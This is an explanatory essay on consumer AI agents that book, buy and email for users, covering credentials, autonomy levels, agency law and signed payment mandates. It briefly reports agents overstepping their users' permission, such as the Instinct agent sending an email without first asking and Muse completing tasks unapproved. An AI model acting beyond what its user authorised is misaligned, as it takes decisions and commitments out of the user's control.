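# Human Responsibility and Oversight When AI Agents Act for Users Online

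## What it means for an agent to act for a user

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out steps in other software to reach a goal given by a person, called its user. Consumer agents work for individuals rather than businesses. They book tables, buy shoes, cancel subscriptions and answer email. Users delegate a task when they give it to an agent with some discretion over how to do it. By late 2026, several companies offered consumer agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

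An agent can carry out a task that a chatbot would only help with. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of email: a chatbot helps a person word a reply, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a response and send it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work on competition, financial services, data protection and communications, gives a more precise definition in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). Under this definition, an agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting that runs over several steps. Looking things up is not enough to make a system an agent, since many chatbots can search the web.

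### The working loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for up to $450. The agent handles this request using a language model and scaffolding. The language model takes in text, and often pictures of a screen, and produces text. The scaffolding is ordinary software that feeds the model its input and turns its output into clicks, keystrokes and messages to other programs. The model cannot press a button itself, so it produces an instruction to open a page or select a date, and the scaffolding executes it.

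1. **Goal.** The model receives the user's sentence along with whatever the agent has stored about the user, such as free dates in a calendar or a past complaint about hostels.
2. **Plan.** The model splits the goal into smaller tasks: settle the dates, search for rooms, discard those above $450, choose one, fill in the guest form, pay.
3. **Read.** The agent opens a page of search results, or it calls a tool, which means that it sends a query in a fixed format to another program and gets an answer back.
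4. **Act.** It selects a room, enters the guest's name, ticks the box that accepts the hotel's terms and submits the payment.
5. **Check.** It reads the page that comes next. If the room has sold out, or taxes have pushed the total to $470, the model revises the plan and the agent goes back to searching.

The loop stops when the model's output marks the goal as met, or when the agent needs something that only the user can supply. It can run for hours, as in ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 and which breaks a project into smaller steps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). It can also run too fast to follow. The DRCF warns that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a commentary on the regulators' paper, calls it "action bundling" when an agent combines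 steps that a shopper would normally decide on separately.

The Lisbon instruction specifies a city, a number of nights and a maximum price. It leaves out the neighbourhood, the size of the bed, breakfast, and whether the user can cancel. Any booking settles all of these, so the model has to fill them in from stored preferences, a guess at what travellers usually want, or whatever the website had preselected. The loop itself does not distinguish the user's choices from those the model supplied. A provider (the company that supplies the agent) can design the agent to ask the user at such points, but it has to decide which gaps are worth asking about.

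Public tests don't reliably show how often agents get through the loop without error. The DRCF cites GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that are conceptually simple for people but require tools such as web search. In the original study, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%; several leading agents have since reached the mid-to-high 80s. The regulators are cautious about this gain because developers can run a benchmark repeatedly and tune their systems to it. The regulators still describe many general-purpose agents as error-prone in open-ended tasks. Meta wrote that its own agent, Muse, "can and will still make mistakes", in a post quoted in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*.

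### How an agent reaches a service, and with which credentials

To book anything, the agent must get access to a service, meaning the website, shop, bank or platform on which it acts. There are four main ways to get access, and each depends on a different credential, which proves to the service who is asking and what they may do.

The most direct way for an agent to act for a user is through the user's own browser session. When a person logs in to a website, the site places a small file, called a session cookie, in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. An agent operating this browser needs no password because the cookie already identifies its requests as the user's. It can do nearly everything the user could do on the site, from reading old orders to changing the delivery address. Soha's *OpenAI dots ra mắt 2026 giúp ChatGPT tự động làm việc* (2026) reports that dots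 can work on the user's own laptop if the user allows it.

By default, though, a dot uses a browser on a computer in OpenAI's cloud, and Muse and its rivals use browsers in their own companies' clouds. These cloud computers do not have the user's cookies, so the agent has to sign in with the user's password. The ChatGPT agent of July 2025 prompted its user to log in when a site required it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). The newer products store the passwords instead. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes secure storage that lets Muse use a login without seeing it, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Hiding a password from the model makes the password harder to leak but does not limit what the agent can do once it has signed in.

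With a connected account, the user instead approves the agent's access on a permission screen run by a service such as Google, which then issues an access token. The token is a string of characters that lets the agent use only certain functions of the account, and it works until someone revokes it. A Muse user, for example, can let the agent read mail but not send it. Engadget lists Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health among Muse's connections, and OpenAI advertises more than 4,000 apps for dots. Revoking a token stops only future access. ENTER.CO's *Instinct por WhatsApp, así funciona el asistente personal* reports that early testers of Instinct, an agent that takes instructions by WhatsApp, text message or phone call, found that information from Gmail remained after they had disconnected the account. The company later added a way to delete it.

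The agent's remaining route is an API (application programming interface), which a service offers for other software to use. Several shared standards now exist so that agents need not learn each API separately. The Model Context Protocol lets AI models connect directly to a retailer's internal systems, as Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) explains. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI built with the payments company Stripe and several merchants, covers the purchase itself. The agent sends an order in a fixed format and never has to interpret a web page. Its credential can also be tightly limited. Under that protocol, a payment token works only for a specific merchant and amount, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts new ChatGPT buy button and open source agentic commerce*. A thief who stole a token for one hotel and $438 could do little with it,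 whereas a stolen session cookie would open the whole account.

In practice, these routes overlap. Connected accounts usually run over APIs too, and Muse can write its own connection wherever a service has a public API. Payment is often separate from login. Muse can pay with a one-time card from Stripe's Link wallet, so an agent may enter a shop with the user's password and pay with a card number the user has never seen. Instinct has its own email address, which it uses to write to companies and open accounts, so a shop may be dealing with an account that the user never personally opened. According to ENTER.CO, Instinct can also phone businesses.

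### Five levels of autonomy

The DRCF sorts systems by how much they do without a person. The trip to Lisbon looks different at each of its five levels.

| Level | What the system does | The trip to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Answers a single request, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarises a hotel's cancellation policy that the user has pasted in |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, searches and proposes, but leaves execution to the user | Compares rooms and presents a shortlist; the user makes the booking |
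| Operator | Carries a bounded task from start to finish once the user authorises it | Finds and books a room after the user asks for three nights up to $450 |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, and needs approval for high-impact decisions | Finds a free weekend in the calendar and a cheap fare, drafts the trip and asks before paying |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Runs the year's travel budget, booking and rebooking without asking |

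Between assistant and operator, execution passes from the person to the software. Between operator and collaborator, some of the initiative passes too.

In the March 2026 paper, the regulators placed most working systems at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. That was a fair description of the market. In November 2025, CNA Luxury's *What Is agentic AI* had reported that AI travel agents could not yet book independently. Some new products still don't. The assistant that the travel platform Agoda (2026) extended to 21 markets in November 2026 plans a trip and checks live prices, but leaves the booking to the traveller.

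The collaborator level, however, is no longer theoretical. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is close to the regulators' definition, since the dot begins unprompted and a person approves the request. But this is OpenAI's account of its own product, and The Indian Express reports that a dot without an assigned task can only read. It cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser, so on its own initiative it can only notice things and propose actions.

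No mainstream consumer product is an autonomous actor. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, released to a limited group of US subscribers in November, requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI eventually plans to loosen that check by letting users delegate purchases in advance within set spending limits, product categories and time periods, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). Some agents already act without approval in smaller ways. Muse completes what Meta considers low-risk tasks without sign-off, and in one case mentioned by ENTER.CO, Instinct sent an email without first asking permission.

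Ashurst's *DRCF*, a law firm's note on the paper, treats the five levels as a foundation for governance, arguing that the regulatory implications grow with autonomy. The level is a weaker guide for consumers because it measures how much the system does unasked, not how much harm a mistake would do. An operator that pays for the wrong room can do more harm than a collaborator that only suggests it.

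### Who is involved, and three ways of answering for an act

Booking a room online involves a user and a service. If an agent makes the booking, its provider is involved too. The agent's actions may also affect other people, called third parties, such as a friend whose name and passport number the agent enters for the second guest.

An agent's provider may be several firms. Agoda's assistant runs on OpenAI's models and draws on Google's Gemini for restaurants and sights. Meta, by contrast, built both Muse and its underlying model. The DRCF calls the difficulty of having several firms involved the "many hands" problem. As Digital Watch summarises it, one company supplies the model, another builds the system and a third deploys it, and each contributes to a bad outcome. The parties may also want different things. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*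 reports that Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while steering shoppers towards its own agent, Alexa. An agent can therefore have a user's permission to shop on a site without having the site's permission.

When something goes wrong, people ask who is responsible, and they may mean any of three things.

*Responsibility* for an act means being the person who should answer for it and take the blame or credit. For example, if a user gives an agent the wrong date for a dinner, the agent sends the invitation, and a friend arrives on the wrong day, the user owes the friend an apology, even though no court or regulator is involved.

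*Accountability* is having to explain an act to someone who can impose consequences. Suppose a data protection regulator asks a provider to explain why its agent sent a passport number to a hotel, and the provider is obliged to answer. The provider has to produce its records and give its reasons, even if the hotel needed the number and nobody was harmed.

*Liability* is a legal duty to bear a loss or pay for a harm. For example, a bank may be legally required to refund a card payment that its customer never authorised, even if nobody at the bank did anything wrong.

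Legal responsibility, blame and financial loss are separate questions. According to Digital Watch's account of the DRCF paper, UK regulators will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence from a firm. The firm therefore remains answerable for its legal duties, but this does not settle whether a consumer who used the agent deserves blame, or which of them bears the financial loss.

### The Lisbon booking

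The agent in the example finds a room on a hotel's own website. It enters the user's details, accepts the hotel's conditions and pays $438 with the user's card. The room is non-refundable.

The city is right, the stay is three nights and the price is $12 under the limit. The hotel described the room accurately, the software did not malfunction and no criminal interfered. The user had given no instruction about cancellation, and would have preferred a room with the option. Even so plain a case leaves a good deal open:

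- Did an instruction about a city, three nights and a price permit the agent to give up the chance of a refund?
- When the agent ticked the box that accepted the hotel's terms, who accepted them?
- At what point could the user have stopped the booking? Before a payment through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, according to Khaama Press. Does a yes to those four things cover a cancellation policy?
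- If the policy had been on the screen, would an ordinary user have noticed it?
- Why this room? Would it matter if the provider earned a commission on it?
- Is anyone to blame: the user who left something out, the provider whose agent did not ask, or nobody?
- If the user falls ill and cannot travel, who bears the $438?
- What does the provider owe to people other than this one customer, and who can make it comply?

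## How delegation changes the way people use the internet

A user with an agent writes one sentence to book the Lisbon room and later reads one message. Booking it by hand may easily take an hour. The user types the dates into a booking site, scrolls past the sponsored listings, opens six hotels in separate tabs and reads the worst reviews of each. Along the way they notice that one room costs $10 more than another but allows free cancellation, and they realise that this matters to them. They then fill in the form, tick the box for the hotel's conditions, probably without reading them, and pay.

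| Act | By browsing | By delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | The user picks the sites and sets the filters | The agent picks and sets them, and the user never sees the rooms it discarded |
| Comparing | The user weighs price against photographs, location and reviews | The agent ranks the rooms by the instruction and fills the gaps with guesses |
| Reading terms | The policy is on the user's screen, read or unread | The policy passes through the model, and the user learns what the agent's message includes |
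| Consenting | The user ticks the box and pays | The agent does both, sometimes after the user has approved a summary |

Users who delegate shopping to an agent can lose the chance to read the terms. Many shoppers skip them, but the law relies on people having that chance. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, an article for retailers, notes that existing rules generally require consumers to understand key terms such as cancellation rights. How much the user still consents to depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market, contrasts ChatGPT agent, which stopped for approval before sensitive operations, with the agent in Perplexity's browser, Comet, which continued on its own once started.

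Searching and comparing are a bigger loss, because people often work out what they want while they look. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) shows Comet's agent looking for a return flight from Boston to San Diego for a user attending a conference. The user preferred direct late-night flights and wanted a low price, but gave no dates. The agent looked up the conference dates, filtered for direct flights and then for late departures, and found few options. It then widened the dates and found that overnight flights leaving a day earlier were much cheaper. Leaving a day earlier might mean paying for a hotel night or missing a day of work, and the agent introduced that trade-off by changing a search filter. The agent stopped at a recommendation, so the user could still turn it down.

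### Who uses agents, and for what

The same study gives the most detailed picture of what people delegate. Yang and colleagues, five of the six from Perplexity itself, drew on all desktop use of Comet between July and October 2025, covering millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. They classified every agentic query from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent. A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email account, so a web search alone did not count.

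Productivity, which includes documents, email and account settings, made up 36% of these queries. Learning and research accounted for 21%, media and entertainment for 16%, shopping for 10%, and jobs and travel for about 7% each. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Just over half of all queries were for personal purposes.

For each kind of query, the study also counts how often users asked the agent to search and how often they asked it to complete the task. One query can include both.

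| Kind of query | Asked for a search | Asked for the final act |
|---|---|---|
| Lodging | 93% | 5.5% (book) |
| Flights and transport | 93% | 9.5% (book) |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% (book) |
| Goods | 72% | Under 5% (buy) |
| Email | 49% | 10% (send) |
| Job applications | 57% | 66% (complete an application) |

The figures are weaker evidence than they seem for the idea that people let the agent search but insist on paying themselves. Someone who books by hand also runs many searches for each booking, so bookings would be a small share of queries even if agents made every one. The study also counts what users requested, so it does not show how often the agent succeeded or how often users took over and booked by hand.

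The job applications suggest that people will let an agent take the final step when it costs no money, even if that step presents them to an employer. Restaurant bookings fit this pattern, since most require no payment. Flights fit it less well, since users asked the agent to book them more often than hotel rooms, even though flights are often harder to cancel.

Comet's early users were unrepresentative of the public. Adoption rose steeply with a country's income per head, and workers in digital technology made up 28% of those who tried the agent. In Perplexity's own survey of early users, the typical respondent was a man aged 35 or over who worked full-time in the technology industry. Yang and colleagues also report that users who joined at the July launch made nine times as many agentic queries on average as those who gained access in October. Some of that difference must reflect enthusiasm,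 but the July users also had fifteen weeks to make queries, compared with three for the October users.

Newer figures are larger but less informative about delegation. Retail Dive reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, claimed more than 350 million customers had used the company's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, within a year. That total presumably includes people who asked it only one question. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's work agent Codex, found the move to agents smallest among individual users, larger in organisations and largest among OpenAI's own staff. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes that there is little evidence on how common action-taking agents are. The Comet data predate the worldwide release of dots by over a year, so they describe people trying out a less capable kind of product.

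### What people say they would delegate

Surveys that directly measure willingness to delegate have conflicting headline results. *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the DRCF's late-2026 report on AI and consumers, which cites polling done by others. In one survey, 66% of respondents trusted AI with price comparisons, but only 11% would trust it to place the order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. The DRCF's *Call for Input* explains that the regulators' project set out to gather research and views, particularly from consumer groups.

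The 60% figure almost certainly comes from a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for ACI Worldwide, a payments company, because *UK consumers wary of AI shopping agents & payments* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the same result from that survey. Lewis Silkin names no source for the 66% and 11% figures, so the sample and exact questions behind them are unknown.

Other surveys sound far more welcoming:

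- PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* draws on 2,299 US adults.
- ChannelX's *64% of UK Consumers Want to Use Agentic AI for Shopping* (2026) reports on 1,000 UK online shoppers, in research released by PayPal and the software company Commerce.
- In Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce*, about two-thirds of respondents use shopping agents or would use them to save time and find better prices.

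Visa and PayPal both stand to gain from agents that make payments, so their headlines should be discounted somewhat. But most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions asked. People can be interested in trying an agent without being ready to trust it with money, as they must when it places an order. This gap appears within a single study by Radial, a company that fulfils online orders. CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don’t Touch the Card* (2026) reports that 58% of Radial's respondents were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done it.

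The 60% in the ACI survey is only people's guess at how they would react to a mistake that has not happened, so the survey's more detailed results are more useful. Half of the respondents trusted AI to find the best price, and 43% trusted it to keep to a spending limit. Only 18% trusted it to act in their financial best interests, and 69% did not trust AI even when it follows rules they have set. So people also worry about what an agent will do when it obeys them. The agent in the Lisbon example followed every term of its instruction and still paid for a room that the user would not have chosen.

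People are also more cautious when they cannot undo the result. Lewis Silkin's summary contrasts a bad café recommendation, which hardly troubles consumers, with an irreversible payment they never authorised. In finance, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that people mainly use AI to summarise, explain and compare, and are less willing to use it as it becomes more autonomous. Still, 13% of consumers would give AI real-time access to their banking data.

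These attitudes may not last. In interviews for *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a small study about household energy, all the participants at first preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it. One participant, who could not understand energy tariffs, was already happy to let AI find the best one.

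### When the visitor is software

A booking site earns money from its visitors' attention as well as their bookings, but it loses that attention when an agent visits instead. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browser agents, describes two ways agents read a page. Some extract text from the page's code and its accessibility tree, a structured description of buttons, links and headings that screen readers also use. Others work from a picture of the page, and some combine the two.

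An agent that reads only text may receive a banner advertisement as a short label or miss it altogether. An agent that reads images will receive the banner, which might affect its choice. But neither agent will remember the brand when shopping next month, and the user never saw the page, so an advertiser who pays for human attention has bought very little. Some of that money may move to the agents' providers in return for a place among the recommendations.

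AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* describes different ways services have responded to agents. eBay excludes agents that act for shoppers. Shopify requires them to include a step where a person reviews the purchase. Etsy, Walmart and others worked with Google on a common protocol for agents and merchants. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet's agent did not identify itself.

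Agents also make it easier to compare options. A person might stop after looking at six hotels because the seventh would take another five minutes, while an agent can check fifty. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), suggests that agents could continuously look for better deals in the background. For example, an agent could monitor energy tariffs all year and switch supplier whenever it found a better tariff. Suppliers that now profit from customers who don't switch would have to offer them better deals.

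Whether this lowers prices depends partly on what the agents compare. If most of them filter by price, a hotel has good reason to advertise a $438 non-refundable room and charge extra for everything else. The CMA also warns that sellers' own pricing agents could react to one another and weaken competition without any agreement between the firms.

The agent's provider gains a position between buyers and sellers. If most travellers ask an agent to find them a room, a hotel that the agent never mentions loses those customers, however good its website is. *Agentic AI in Retail*, a forecast by the consultancy Bain, describes an extreme case in which agents become marketplaces that control the transaction and keep the customer data, while shops only ship the goods, though Bain expects a milder outcome.

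The Comet data show little sign of such a shift so far. People used the agent on Booking.com for 55% of lodging queries and on Amazon for 43% of queries about goods, and both sites were already dominant. But an agent provider could become hard to avoid without replacing such sites. The CMA notes that an agent's memory of its user's preferences may be difficult to move elsewhere. Someone who switched to a rival after two years would then have to start again with an agent that didn't know which hotels they had complained about.

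### What choosing for oneself is worth

In *The End of Shopping*, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher dispute the assumption in all of this that searching and comparing are work people would be glad to lose. According to the article's abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, agents could improve both consumer satisfaction and competition, but shopping also has economic, psychological and cultural stakes that people overlook. Bartholomew (2026) notes in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, an essay written with Becher, that Americans spend more time shopping than on education, volunteering or talking on the phone.

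Bartholomew and Becher (2026), in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, argue that an agent that buys at once cuts short the pleasure of looking forward to a purchase. They also see choosing as a form of authorship, because people express their judgement and ethics in what they buy, and their choices help to shape who they are. For example, a person might pay more for coffee from a cooperative, which an agent optimising for price would not do for them. They then extend the argument from the shopper to society. Consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of US gross domestic product, and they hold that the habits of evaluation and judgement it cultivates extend well beyond shopping. On this view, an agent that works perfectly is more troubling than one that fails, because people will stop choosing only if they can rely on it.

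They cite a study of travel bookings in which participants who learned that their choices could be predicted deliberately picked trips that did not match their own stated preferences. This is good evidence that people want to make their own choices, even if they end up with a worse trip, but it does not show that shopping improves people's judgement or that their judgement declines without it. The CMA raises a similar possibility, that long reliance on agents could leave people less able to spot errors, but presents it as a risk rather than a finding.

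Bartholomew and Becher also mention Mastercard's claim that its assistant, Shopping Muse (unrelated to Meta's agent), turns 15% to 20% more visitors into buyers than ordinary search does. Mastercard presents this as a selling point for merchants, whereas an agent that worked for the user might talk them out of the purchase.

A more basic objection is that the value of choosing varies enormously with the thing chosen. Comparing electricity tariffs shapes hardly anyone's identity. The user in the Lisbon example also still decides whether to travel, where, when and for how much, which are the choices that matter most to many people. A defender of the argument can reply that people discover some of their preferences by choosing. The user who browsed for an hour found out that they cared about cancellation, which no agent could have looked up. This seems to me the strongest argument for choosing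 by hand, and it applies mostly to purchases that people make too rarely to know what they want.

The case for delegation starts with people who don't have an hour to spend browsing. Comparing deals, switching providers, cancelling subscriptions and pursuing complaints all take time and concentration, and the CMA notes that households short of time, confidence or capacity do worst at them. A parent with two jobs who stays with an expensive supplier because they never compare tariffs pays more without having exercised any judgement.

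Disability changes the comparison further. A blind person may be unable to finish a booking on a website whose buttons have no labels for a screen reader, and someone who cannot easily use a mouse may need far longer than an hour. If the alternative is to ask a relative to book the room, the relative is already doing much of the choosing, and an agent could return some of it to the traveller. An agent that relies on the accessibility tree has the same problem with missing labels as a screen reader, but one that can also read an image of the page may be able to work without them.

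Some users feel that AI gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore frequently linked their use over time to a greater sense of personal agency. People who felt the opposite would probably not have become daily users. The finding also applies only partly to agents, because a chatbot leaves the final action to the user.

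The benefits to people with little time or capacity are also still mostly predictions. The CMA describes what agents could do, and the early users of Comet were largely well-paid people comfortable with technology, who needed the help least.

Bartholomew and Becher observe that consumers seem to want to choose their own level of engagement, and an agent can let them do so. The same person might let it renew their car insurance every year without discussion but want to spend an evening looking at rooms in Lisbon. If the agent presented four rooms with the cancellation terms of each, the user would save most of the search time and still find out that they cared about a refund.

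## Authority: what the user has permitted the agent to do

The Lisbon user specified a city, a number of nights and a maximum price, and the agent booked a non-refundable room. Whether it was allowed to do so depends on its authority, meaning the acts the user has permitted it to do for them. Lawyers have dealt with this problem for centuries through the law of agency, which determines when someone who buys, sells or signs on another person's behalf (the agent) can commit that person (the principal). Courts have yet to apply this law to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, a note on purchases by AI agents from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Its categories are still useful for working out what an instruction permits.

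### Express, implied and apparent authority

*Express authority* comes from the principal's own words. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an instruction to buy two Bon Jovi tickets for next Saturday's 8 pm show at up to $400 each. That instruction does not authorize the agent to buy tickets for a different night or at $420 each.

*Implied authority* covers acts that the principal never mentioned but that the task requires or the principal would evidently accept. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a whiskey bar manager who is in charge of the menu and orders mocktail supplies in January. She has implied authority to buy them, though nobody told her to, because deciding what the bar serves is her job.

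*Apparent authority* protects a seller who reasonably believes that the agent has the principal's permission, even if the agent does not have it. In Stern and Greenwood's example, the bar manager tells a distributor that she may sign for new products. Her word alone is not usually enough, because the seller's belief has to rest on something the principal said or did. The case is clearer if the bar's owner introduces the manager to the distributor as the person who does the buying, but privately forbids her to spend more than $1,000. If she then orders $3,000 of gin, the owner will probably have to honour the order, since the distributor had no way of knowing about the limit.

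A principal can also ratify an act, which means accepting it after the fact. A traveller who discovers that the agent booked the wrong hotel and decides to stay there anyway has probably ratified the booking.

The user's express authority covers Lisbon, three nights and a price of $438. It does not settle the refund, which the user never mentioned.

Implied authority is the most likely basis for the non-refundable rate. Every room comes with some cancellation policy, so permission to book a room must include permission to accept one, and non-refundable rates are common. But the strength of this argument depends on the alternatives. If the hotel offered the same room with free cancellation for $10 more, the agent could have kept the refund and stayed under $450, and few people would give up a refund to save $10. If the cheapest refundable room in the city cost $600, the agent had little choice.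 If the agent had a record showing that the user's last five bookings were all refundable, it had good reason to ask first. Without facts like these, implied authority probably covers the room, but only narrowly.

The hotel has a simpler case. It received a valid card and a form completed with the user's personal details. If it knew software was making the booking, these gave it reason to believe the user had permitted the software to do so. That belief could protect the hotel even if the agent had paid $470, because the hotel never saw the $450 limit. The user's complaint would then be against the provider.

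### Why short instructions and account permissions leave gaps

Writing a complete instruction would take as long as making the booking, so people leave most of it out. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law and AI, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reschedule the afternoon's meetings around a 3 pm dentist appointment. The agent has to decide which meetings to move, what to tell the other people, and whether to mention the dentist. The user may care a lot about the last of these but not have thought of it while typing. Longer instructions help only with the gaps the user foresees.

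Permission to access an account doesn't fill these gaps. An access token that lets an agent send email lets it send a resignation letter as well as a dinner invitation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) traces the problem to OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" screens. The token's list of permitted functions is fixed when the service issues it, but an agent can combine those functions into actions that nobody listed.

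Ibrahim and Li propose attaching conditions to each delegation and checking them whenever the agent acts. An agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets, or to read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company network. These conditions narrow what the agent can do, but they don't prevent it from making unwanted edits to a proposal. The user has normally authorized only part of what an agent's technical permissions allow.

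### Recording authority with signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to record a user's authority for a purchase in a form that shops and banks can check. Google announced it in September 2025. In April 2026, the company gave it to FIDO, an industry group that develops shared standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

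AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two digitally signed documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. A signer uses a secret key to sign a mandate, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

| Mandate | Contents for a finished purchase | Limits the user can set in advance | Who checks it |
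|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The seller's own signed statement of the order | Which sellers; which items and how many | The seller |
| Payment | The seller to be paid, the amount, the card or other means of payment, and a code that links the payment to the order | Price range, total budget, sellers, cards, dates, and how often the agent may pay | The company that supplies the payment credential, the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

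With the user present, the Lisbon booking would go like this:

1. The agent puts together the booking, and the hotel returns a signed checkout with the room and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen in a wallet app.
3. The screen shows the user the order and the payment. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs.
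4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's card details. That company checks the mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
6. The hotel's payment processor confirms that the token is for this order and takes the money. The agent receives signed receipts.

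The trusted surface must run on predictable code with no language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows an approved provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. A mandate signed this way shows that the provider vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that provider.

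If the user will be absent, the agent must first tell them how it has interpreted their request. The user then signs open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. These mandates contain the agent's public key, so other software cannot use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. One sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent spend up to $200 on a pair of trainers and expires after an hour. When the agent finds a matching item, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the seller and the payment companies check them against the user's limits.

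A seller that doubts that an order is what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm it. AP2 mentions requests that don't name a specific product as a reason to do this, and the Lisbon instruction was such a request. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which builds mandates into a wider shopping standard, adds that once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither may revert to an unsigned checkout.

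The user could not easily have protected the refund in advance. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on sellers and items, but none on refunds. The protocol's first version could require a purchase to be refundable, as open-experiments' *AP2 Integration*, a developer's sample, shows in a mandate for concert tickets. The current version lets developers add new types of limit, so the travel industry could restore this one. Until then, the user would need the agent to list only refundable rates, which works only if the hotel gives those rates their own item codes.

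A user who is present has a better chance of noticing a hotel's cancellation terms. The sample order in AP2's specification includes a returns policy alongside the price, so a hotel could put its cancellation terms in the statement it signs. But AP2 leaves the contents of that statement to other standards.

### Delegation credentials and signed identification

AP2 covers only purchases. An agent that answers email or changes a delivery address needs some other proof of its authority, such as a delegation credential. This is a signed statement that a particular person allows a particular agent to do certain things until a certain date.

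The European Union's digital identity wallet could hold such credentials. In *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, Rida (2025) gives the example of a credential stating that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y, which a shop could verify online. Services must not reject such a credential merely because it is electronic, though Rida expects the system to arrive gradually.

Other proposals cover more than spending. *PAP* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes a mandate that also limits which information an agent may disclose, so a user could let it give a hotel the guest's name but not a passport number. If the mandate lists no permitted acts, the agent is not allowed to do anything. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent its own identity and tying its acts to a responsible human, partly to stop owners from disowning what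 their agents did. Systems would reject an agent that uses a permission it was never granted, exceeds its budget or continues past its time limit.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. A travel agent might hand the restaurant booking to a restaurant agent. Ibrahim and Li argue that authority should narrow at every handover, so that the restaurant agent could reserve a table but not change the flight. AP2 does not yet cover handovers between shopping agents.

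A website may also want to know which software is visiting. With signed identification, the agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the website uses a public key to check that they came from a known provider. Davis Wright Tremaine describes several such schemes, including Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Framework, and Hardt (2026) drafts a more general one in *AAuth Protocol*. Such a signature can show that a request came from Muse, for example, but not what Muse's user asked for. Mastercard's version also links a specific agent to a customer's account and to the mandates the customer approved. A site can still turn away an agent it recognises, and the next section covers what follows if the agent enters anyway.

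### What a signed record can prove

According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), AP2's mandates guarantee that nobody has altered them, that they come from the holder of the key, and that they have not expired. These guarantees are enough to settle some disputes. A user who claims the limit was $400 will struggle to win the dispute if the signed mandate has $450. If the agent pays $470 under the same mandate, the user can show that the agent broke the limit.

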